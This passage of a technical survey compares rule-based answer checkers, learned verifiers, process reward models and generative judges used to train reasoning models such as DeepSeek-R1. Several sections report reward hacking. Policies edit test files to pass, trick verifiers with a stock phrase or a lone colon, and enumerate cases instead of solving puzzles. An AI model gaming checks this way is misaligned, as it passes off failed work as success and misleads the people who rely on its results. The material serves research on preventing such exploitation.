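This is a clear reason not to train on that reward for long, but it doesn't establish that neural rewards are worse than rules for reasoning. The helpfulness model was trained without reasoning problems and scored only final answers. A reward model trained on the correctness of programs, like the one in DeepSeek-Coder-V2, might have behaved differently.

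The graph may reflect something other than reward hacking, with the policy becoming more helpful in conversation while losing some of its programming ability, as InternLM2 did on some tests after reinforcement learning. To show that the policy was exploiting the reward model, DeepSeek would need evidence that people did not prefer the later, higher-scoring answers.

R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the final training stage, which included the 400 steps with preference rewards. This suggests that a short period of preference training can be harmless, although the reasoning prompts and rule-based rewards in that stage may have offset any damage.

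A better test would be to train the same policy twice on the same mathematics problems, once with an answer check and once with a neural model trained on that check's labels, and measure accuracy on new problems throughout both runs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 comes closest to this for programming, and its learned reward performed better. That experiment may have been too short for reward hacking to appear, or the missing test cases may have made its rules unusually poor.

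DeepSeek's case for rules therefore rests more on R1-Zero's success than on evidence that reward models fail. R1-Zero shows that simple checks can support a training run of more than 10,000 steps without a reward model that needs updating. For tasks such as writing, where no such check exists, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples for SFT and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

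### OREAL and Skywork-OR1

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Skywork also based their reasoning rewards on correct results in 2025, though each changed a different part of the method.

R1's rules give each solution one reward, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in it. If a 10,000-token solution fails because of one slip near the end, training also makes the correct steps before it less probable. Shanghai AI Laboratory's OREAL addresses this. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, reports that OREAL starts from the outcome reward and adds an estimated reward for individual tokens, and that researchers used it to train a strong 7B model. DeepSeek avoided estimated signals of this kind. If the estimates are wrong, training can still reinforce the wrong tokens.

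Skywork's reasoning model, Skywork-OR1, uses verifiers for mathematics and code. Much of *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) is about the loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy settles on one approach too early, its answers to a problem tend to be all right or all wrong, so GRPO has no differences in reward to use. Skywork found that an early loss of variety was generally associated with worse performance. It adjusted training to keep the answers varied and dropped the penalty that DeepSeek had kept for moving away from the reference model.

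*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rules and models more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on Skywork's training problems for 700 steps with three different rewards. One used only rules, and the other two combined rules with a language model that checked answers. One of these combinations did better than rules alone, mainly because it accepted more of the correct answers. The other, with a 1.5B verifier, did much worse than both. By step 400, its rewards had moved far away from GPT-4o's judgements of the same answers, a sign that the policy was exploiting the verifier. A model-based check can therefore improve on rules for reasoning, but the result depends on how well the verifier resists exploitation during training.

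## How answer checkers fail

DeepSeek used rules to reward R1's reasoning because it expected policies to exploit a learned reward model. But a rule-based checker can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive), and the policy learns from both kinds of error.

If a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate of ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate of ρ⁻, the average reward is 1 − ρ⁻ for a right answer and ρ⁺ for a wrong one. The difference is

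J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect checker has a J of 1. If the errors are random, a checker with a J of 0.5 gives a weaker training signal that still favours correct answers. The policy learns nothing when J is zero and learns to give wrong answers when J is negative.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow training. In one experiment they cite, flipping rewards for 40% of questions (a J of 0.2) only lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score from 75.9% to 72.0%, although Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, even when they are rare at first.

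### Right answers in the wrong form

A mathematics checker extracts the final answer, standardises the notation and compares the result with the reference. It may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* measured such errors for three common checkers, including Qwen's, on problems from four training sets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. This second figure fell to 78% on Skywork's training problems and below 60% on general science questions. It also fell as policies got stronger, because stronger policies solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

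Settings also affect how many correct answers a checker accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

Under GRPO, a single wrong rejection can have a large effect. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, but the checker rejects one because of its notation. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, while a perfect checker would have given all eight zero. The policy then learns to use the notation the checker accepts, which may be harmless. But if the checker rejects every correct answer to a problem, the policy gets no training signal from solving it.

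The hybrid verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness* sends all answers that the rules reject to a language model, which checks them again. It raised the policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 but increased training time by 26%. The gain was 3.6 points on general science, where the rules rejected more than half of the correct answers.

StepFun, another Chinese developer, reports a similar result in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). It trained an internal model for 450 steps and found that model-based verifiers for science and mathematics tasks beat the rule-based checker Math-Verify by 2.0% on average.

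The cause of this gain is less clear. StepFun's verifier for these tasks is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its grading instructions require it to check each step and fail a solution with faulty reasoning even if the final answer is right. If the ablation used the same instructions, the gain may come from accepting more right answers, rejecting those reached through faulty reasoning, or both. StepFun does not break the average down by benchmark, and a 450-step run is short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

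### Models that accept wrong answers

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested how accurately verifiers judge an answer when they can see the reference. The main test set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and at least two people checked every label. The hard set has 1,000 answers on which five strong language models split three to two. The last row of the table is a simple calculation for comparison:

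| Verifier | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.4 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 94.8 | 79.7 |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 91.8 | 85.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0 | 70.9 |

On the main set, Math-Verify was fairly accurate on numerical answers (85.6%) but hardly better than chance on multiple-choice questions (55.0%) and answers in words (51.6%). The larger language models did well on all three types.

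Results differ on the hard set because 709 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared answers with references in Qwen3's training, did worse than a program that rejects every answer. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models tend to accept wrong answers. However, the set was selected using disagreements among five models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. At most three of the five could be right about any answer, so the selection lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score. Math-Verify probably did well largely because it readily rejects answers.

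Verifiers also depend heavily on the reference answer. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy on the main set fell from 92.4% to 77.3%. This drop supports DeepSeek's decision not to let language models score reasoning without a reference.

These tests use ordinary attempts at a problem, but a policy in training can drift towards much stranger text. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution, fooled Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. When researchers trained a policy with a vulnerable judge, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, most of them into empty answers within about 170 steps.

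A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how easily a policy can fool it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the policy exploited a 1.5B verifier even though fine-tuning had improved the verifier's accuracy. After fine-tuning, it accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and its precision also rose. Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking.

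Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different verifiers and found that those with higher scores on their benchmark generally produced better policies, while weak ones could make the model worse. A verifier that misjudges ordinary answers gives bad rewards from the start, but even one that judges them well may accept a lone colon as a correct answer.

A rule placed in front of the model offers little protection, because the model still sees nearly all the wrong answers.

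### Passing the tests without solving the task

Programming rewards usually depend on tests, and a policy may pass them without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a task whose true result is easy to compute. The policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. It works with two files, one for the solution and one for the test, and can change both. It earns reward if the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the solution with the original problem. An answer counts as reward hacking if it passes the test but fails this check.

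Two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The rest improved at the actual task.

The researchers then added a supervised stage for the models that had not cheated. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common when filtering training data, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on this data, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated.

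The cheating also carried over to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a language model used as a grader flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions as cheating before any of this training and 38% afterwards. The grader's labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero and gave the highest true success rate, about 78%. Telling the policy not to change the tests also suppressed cheating, but the true success rate fell to about 40% with a mild instruction and to zero with a strict one.

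*Countdown-Code* shows what can happen when the policy can edit its own test. DeepSeek checked R1's contest programs against hidden test cases, which makes this kind of cheating harder. But hidden tests can be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also describe a 2026 study of logic puzzles in which the policy had to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only its predictions for individual cases. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the cases instead of finding the rule.

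Loopholes do not always grow during training. In another study from the review, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest an explanation based on a tiny model that learns to multiply single digits. They varied how many of the 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, while keeping the number of wrong answers the checker accepted the same in every condition.

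Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose to 16.0% when all the problems shared one. True accuracy was 84% with the shared wrong answer, instead of 97%. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on a problem where the checker accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all problems. Training on a problem where the checker rejects it makes it less likely on all of them.

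The rise to 16.0% is within the margin of error, and the size of the training steps affected whether cheating grew or shrank. The difference between shared and separate errors was more consistent, and may help explain why a judge that accepts an empty answer to almost any question can ruin a policy within a few hundred steps, while a missing test case for one programming problem often does little damage.

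### Gains from rewards without information

Scores can also rise when the reward contains no information about correctness. In the best-known example, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score.

This is puzzling because, when a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong answers both have an expected advantage of zero. The improvement must therefore come from something other than the content of the reward.

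*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500 after training with random or incorrect rewards to contamination. If the model's pretraining data included the MATH-500 problems, even uninformative training might help it recall their solutions. To test this, the researchers created new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards, its gains were small and unstable at best.

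*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points instead to skills the model already has. Its researchers gave OLMo 2, an open model, random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of tokens. When the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, this training raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training with the tokens alone had a sharply different outcome. The prompts contained no problems to memorise, so training probably made the model use an existing ability more reliably. The instruction also asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and some of the gain may come from learning to follow that format. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

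Others doubt that random rewards reliably help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes work that attributes the gains to details of the training algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse.

Contamination and existing skills could both contribute, since a model can already produce a solution it has memorised. A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5-Math model is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works. Comparing two rewards on the same model is safer because either effect should raise both scores. This makes the hybrid verifier's 2.3-point advantage over rules more informative than the 14 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained with rules alone. Testing on problems newer than the model, as DeepSeek did when it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, guards against contamination but not against the effect of existing skills. To check for that effect, researchers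 need a control run with random rewards and, ideally, a second family of models.

### Choosing between rules and learned rewards

For problems with a short, well-defined answer, the evidence favours rule-based checkers over language models. A policy can still get credit from a rule-based checker by guessing, reaching the right number through bad reasoning or benefiting from a bug. For example, one checker in Gupta and Joshi's review accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. But a policy has fewer ways to exploit rules than to exploit a language model, whose verdict it may be able to change with almost any wording.

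The main drawback of rule-based checkers is that they reject some correct answers. Adding a learned score does not necessarily fix this. In Qwen2.5-Math's combined reward, for example, a rejected answer always ranks below an accepted one, even if the rejection was a mistake. Improving answer extraction is a safer first step, and a model-based verifier becomes more useful when answers are in words or can take many forms. A developer who uses one needs to compare its judgments with those of an independent judge throughout training, because a test beforehand cannot cover answers that the policy starts producing only during training.

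Programming rewards need similar care even though they are rule-based. Blocking the policy's access to the tests closes one loophole, but the policy can still exploit whatever the tests don't cover.

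## Rewarding the steps of a solution

Even a perfect answer checker would accept a solution that reaches the right result through wrong reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Qwen researchers Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% on competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). No model did much worse than the rest, so a stronger model may have the same weakness on problems that are hard for it.

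A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Qwen splits a solution at its blank lines and inserts a special marker after each step. At each marker, the reward model gives the probability that the step is correct, which serves as a score between 0 and 1. To rank whole solutions, developers multiply the step scores, average them or take the lowest. (Shanghai AI Laboratory's VisualPRM scores steps in problems with images.)

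### Two ways to label a step

Training a process reward model requires solution steps labelled right or wrong. One labelling method has a language model continue the solution several times from a given step, and uses the share of continuations that reach the known answer as the label. In the other, a person or a language model reads the step and judges whether it is right.

Suppose a jar holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red, and the problem asks for the chance of drawing a red one. The two methods might label a solution like this:

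| Step | Continuations that reach 1/4 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 16/64. | 8 of 8 | Right |
| Cancelling the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64 leaves 1/4. | 8 of 8 | Wrong |
| The answer is 1/4. | 8 of 8 | Not judged after an error |

The second step is invalid, because the same method would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. But it happens to produce the right number here, so the continuations succeed and the step counts as correct.

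The method can also reject correct steps. If a problem is so hard that the model solves it only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations fail in 43% of cases. Continuations therefore measure how likely a particular model is to solve the problem from a given step, not whether the step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "process reward model" for models that predict either one.

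### DeepSeek's three objections

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives three reasons for this but no experimental figures.

The first is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that even in mathematics, some models wrote many short fragments and others a few long paragraphs, so they had a language model divide all the solutions again. A policy may also change how it divides its answers during training. In *ExpRL* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model marked several steps per answer before training with process rewards, but afterwards many of its answers had one step or none. The researchers traced this mainly to a penalty on long answers, and the number of steps varied much more in a run without it. The rule for combining scores could also encourage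 fewer steps. If the reward is the product of the step scores, ten steps scored 0.95 each earn 0.60, while the same reasoning written as two steps with that score earns 0.90.

DeepSeek's second objection is that steps are hard to label, since models may label them badly and people can't label enough of them. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had reference solutions, but the team still discarded about 30% of the solutions they labelled because too few annotators agreed. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors that the team kept. R1's style of reasoning probably makes labelling harder still, because the model often tries something, notices a mistake and starts again. A reward that punished every wrong step would discourage useful attempts.

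The third objection, which DeepSeek raised against neural rewards in general, is that a trained process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and takes substantial resources to retrain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one possible form of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write plausible steps while becoming less reliable. DeepSeek gives no example from its own runs. In its earlier DeepSeekMath experiments, step rewards had worked better than a single reward per answer, though on much shorter solutions.

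DeepSeek accepted that process reward models help to choose among finished answers and to guide a search, but considered the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its own failed attempts did not prove that the approach cannot work.

### Qwen's comparison of labels

The Qwen team described its own experience in the same month, January 2025. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests to compare 7B process reward models trained on labels from different sources. In best-of-eight selection, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer. On ProcessBench, the model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there is none. The ProcessBench score is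 the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero.

| Source of the labels | Solutions | Best of eight | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
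| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best results on ProcessBench, although the dataset was smaller and covered only MATH problems. Qwen's continuation labels seem to have had the weakness described above. The model trained on them classified only 54.4% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions as correct, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. The Math-Shepherd model instead approved almost everything and found only 4% of the errors.

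Best-of-eight selection reverses the order of the three label sources that did best on ProcessBench, putting Qwen's continuation labels first and human labels last. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to selection checking only final answers. A reward model loses a point if it rejects the marble solution because of its second step, but gains the point if it misses the error. The explanation is plausible, but the three scores are within one point of each other, so the order may be partly chance.

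### The agreement filter and its results

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

They also found that a step should count as wrong only if all eight continuations fail. Stricter thresholds made the reward model worse on both tests. After filtering, these right-or-wrong labels worked much better than scoring each step by its share of successful continuations, which gives a correct step a low score when the rest of the problem is hard.

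The filter would remove the marble solution, because the judge finds an error and the continuations don't reveal one. It probably removes most solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, so the training data has few examples of the problem that motivates process reward models. The final models still learned to detect such errors fairly well. Of the 521 solutions of this kind in ProcessBench, the 72B model located the error in about 66%, the 7B model in 56% and a model trained on PRM800K in 33%.

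The table compares the final models with majority voting and with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the earlier reward model that scores whole solutions. The two middle columns show best-of-eight selection for policies of different sizes:

| Method | 7B policy | 72B policy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.2 | 70.2 | – |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.8 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| Qwen process model, 7B | 67.6 | 69.9 | 73.5 |
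| Qwen process model, 72B | 69.3 | 70.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen whole-solution model, 72B | 68.9 | 70.8 | 38.9 |
| At least one of eight is right | 74.7 | 77.5 | – |

On ProcessBench, Qwen's 7B model beat the much larger judge that helped label its training data. The agreement filter probably removed many of the judge's mistakes. The judge scored 61.2, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, beat both with 87.9.

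The 72B process model scored twice as high as the whole-solution model of the same size on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors, but the two were almost equal at selecting right final answers. Finding errors more accurately could still matter to a student who reads the working, or in training, where rewards for flawed solutions accumulate.

Qwen's results weaken DeepSeek's objection to automatic labels, since a model trained on filtered automatic labels detected errors better than one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The results don't address reward hacking, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy and left the use of these reward models in reinforcement learning to later work.

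Skywork released open process reward models with 1.5B and 7B parameters in November 2024, both built on Qwen2.5-Math models. In Skywork's own tests, using the 7B model to choose among 64 solutions from its 8B reasoning model gave an average score of 67.3, compared with 62.9 for majority voting and 68.6 for Qwen's 72B reward model, which scores whole solutions. The 7B model also raised the 8B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 26.0 to 31.3, but slightly lowered its HumanEval score. The 7B model's weaker results in Qwen's comparison may be partly due to the scoring rule, because Skywork averages step scores and Zhang and colleagues multiplied them.

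### DeepSeekMath-V2 grades whole proofs

R1's outcome rewards did not cover mathematical proofs, which usually have no final answer to match. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) trained a prover on proofs, using a learned verifier as the reward. The paper also criticises final-answer rewards in general, because models trained with them often write invalid proofs and approve invalid proofs by others.

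The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the problems it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs for training. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

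Under this formula, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invented the errors it lists. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Its training data came from experts, who graded examples of the verifier's analyses. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But these grades came from the same meta-verifier used in the reward, so people would need to confirm how much the analyses improved.

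The prover has to write a proof and then assess it by the same rubric. Its reward is

R = R_format · (0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verification grade for the self-assessment. The table gives the highest reward possible in each case, with m = 1:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
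|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof with an accurate self-assessment earns more than the same proof presented as correct. This encourages the prover to find and fix errors before it finishes. However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a gap in the proof, a prover that reports the gap and scores itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88, while one that scores itself 1 can earn the full 1.00.

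As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, so DeepSeek kept retraining the verifier. To label new proofs, it ran the verifier many times on each one and had the meta-verifier check every reported problem. A proof was given a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it that score, and a 1 if it confirmed none of the reported problems. In the last two rounds, this procedure entirely replaced human labelling. DeepSeek says spot checks showed that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but it gives no figure.

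The finished model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of six problems, and at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four and received partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's grading. The results required a large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because the verifier used to train the prover also graded the proofs.

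With this model, the verifier looks for errors throughout a proof but gives the whole proof one score, so DeepSeek did not return to step rewards, and nobody has to divide the proof into steps or label each one. As with R1's outcome rewards, that score also counts against the correct parts of a failed proof. DeepSeek did reverse its broader decision against letting a neural model score reasoning without a reference, and it accepted the need to retrain that model. The change makes sense for proofs, which R1's simple checks could not grade, but it does not show that a learned verifier would do better than an answer check on problems whose answers can be checked.

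### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers continued to work on step rewards in 2026, often trying to avoid the labelling problem. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a 2025 method that derives step rewards from right-or-wrong labels on whole solutions, without step labels, and keeps the reward model current by updating it with the policy's latest answers. However, two models from PRIME's researchers scored only about 31 on ProcessBench in Qwen's comparison. Step labels still seem valuable for finding errors, since Qwen's process reward model from January 2025 had the best overall ProcessBench result in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

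Other work uses step scores alongside a correctness check. *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses process reward models to locate wrong steps and build a training signal from them. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to add step scores to GRPO while keeping the reliability of outcome checks.

Step rewards may suit agents better than they suit written reasoning, because each action is a natural step. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask a general decision model one yes-or-no question about each action, standardise the resulting probabilities and add them to the advantage. They tested this on household tasks and web shopping, without step labels or further training of the decision model. The scores can identify useful actions even when every attempt at a task fails. The trained agents took fewer idle actions and explored more instead of going in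 circles. But the decision model stays fixed while the policy changes, so DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking also applies.

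## Judges that write out their reasons: DeepSeek-GRM to DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier lists the problems in a proof before it gives a score. Seven months earlier, in April 2025, DeepSeek had tried written judgements on a much wider range of requests with a reward model called DeepSeek-GRM (generative reward model). By 2026, DeepSeek had stopped using scalar reward models to train its main model, DeepSeek-V4.

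### Asking the same model twice

A scalar reward model computes its score from the prompt and the answer without randomness. If it gives an answer 1.7 once, it will give 1.7 every time, so averaging 32 scores still gives 1.7. A generative reward model samples its words partly at random, so two judgements of the same answer can cover different points and end in different scores. Combining the scores can cancel out some of the errors.

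A judge can write out its reasons and still give a score that hardly depends on them. CLoud, an earlier design, writes a critique and then produces a number through a separate output layer. Researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University rebuilt it for *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, the DeepSeek-GRM paper. Averaging eight scores instead of using one raised its overall test result only from 68.5 to 68.8, because the scores barely changed when the critiques did. A judge that only picks the better of two answers gained 0.6 points from eight votes, but its votes don't show how much better an answer is, and it can't score a single answer.

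Given a prompt and one or more answers, DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for judging the answers, usually with weights. It then critiques each answer and finally gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. In one example, a user asked for a neuroscience review with analogies. DeepSeek-GRM gave weights of 30% each to the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the subject, and 20% each to clarity and appeal. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, a ranking that matched the benchmark's label. A scalar model trained for comparison gave the higher score to the answer that DeepSeek-GRM scored 8.

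### Do written principles help?

The researchers tested this before training the judge. They had GPT-4o write principles for each test question and score the answers by them, four times over, and kept the principles that led to the correct choice. They then compared judges working without principles, with principles they wrote themselves, and with the filtered ones:

| Judge and test | None | Self-written | Filtered |
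|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, exact instructions | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, exact instructions | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

Self-written principles helped in only one of the four comparisons, while filtered principles helped in all of them. But the filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so a principle could pass just because it happened to favour the right answer. The last column therefore shows what very good principles might achieve, and a developer couldn't filter principles this way for questions without labels.

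### Training the judge

The researchers trained Gemma 2 27B in two stages to write better principles and critiques. In the first stage, an older DeepSeek chat model judged each training example three times. The researchers discarded judgements that chose the wrong answer, and dropped examples that the model judged correctly all three times because these were too easy. They also got correct judgements on harder examples by revealing the best answer in the prompt, but some of the resulting critiques contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. They fine-tuned Gemma on 186,000 selected examples and about 1.07 million general instructions.

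The second stage used GRPO on 237,000 examples, with four judgements of each. The reward is

r = +1 if the best answer gets a higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise

A tie counts as a mistake, so the judge has to pick a best answer. When it is given a single answer to a checkable question, it has to output 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Under GRPO, rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as +1 and −1. The researchers needed a fairly strong penalty for drifting away from the initial model. With a weaker one, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question, such as those about harmlessness.

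This method reduces the need for new human labels but still depends on existing preference data. One source was Skywork's cleaned set of about 80,000 pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM, had labelled most of them, so DeepSeek-GRM learned partly to reproduce ArmoRM's choices.

Reinforcement learning raised the judge's overall score from 68.8 to 69.9 when it always chose the most probable next word. It also nearly doubled the benefit of taking eight votes instead of one, from 1.5 to 2.7 points. A version that wrote no principles scored only 67.5. DeepSeek-GRM's principles also helped GPT-4o, which scored 78.1 on Chat Hard with them, slightly more than with its own filtered principles.

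However, the reward depends only on the scores, so a judgement that ranks the answers correctly for a bad reason gets the same +1 as one based on the actual mistake.

### Three votes on two programs

To combine several judgements, DeepSeek-GRM adds up each answer's scores:

total for answer i = s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_ik

where s_ij is the score in judgement j and k is the number of judgements. The answers appear in random order each time to reduce the effect of position. Three votes allow totals from 3 to 30, so ties are less likely than with a single score from 1 to 10.

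Some judgements are poor, so the researchers trained a meta reward model to predict whether a judgement chose the right answer. It rates all the judgements, and only the higher-rated half count towards the total. The meta reward model is scalar, so DeepSeek-GRM's best results still depend on the kind of model it was meant to improve on.

One example in the paper concerns two JavaScript programs that should list the first numbers of a sequence. One adds an unwanted term and gives 11 as the fourth number instead of 8. The other is correct. DeepSeek-GRM judged them three times:

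| Judgement | Faulty program | Correct program | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total of all three | 20 | 27 | |
| Total without the first | 12 | 19 | |

The first judgement attributed a mistake to both programs and scored them equally. Its very low meta score suggests that the filter can detect a bad judgement, although the correct program wins by seven points whether or not this judgement is counted.

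The third judgement received the highest meta score even though its explanation is partly wrong. It implies that the faulty program leaves out the two preceding numbers in the sequence, which the program does include. The meta reward model was trained to predict correct rankings, not specifically to penalise errors like this. Running both programs would have been a more reliable check, and the researchers suggest giving future judges tools such as a code interpreter.

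### Comparison with a scalar model

The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same base model, Gemma 2 27B, for comparison:

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, Arena preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
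| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

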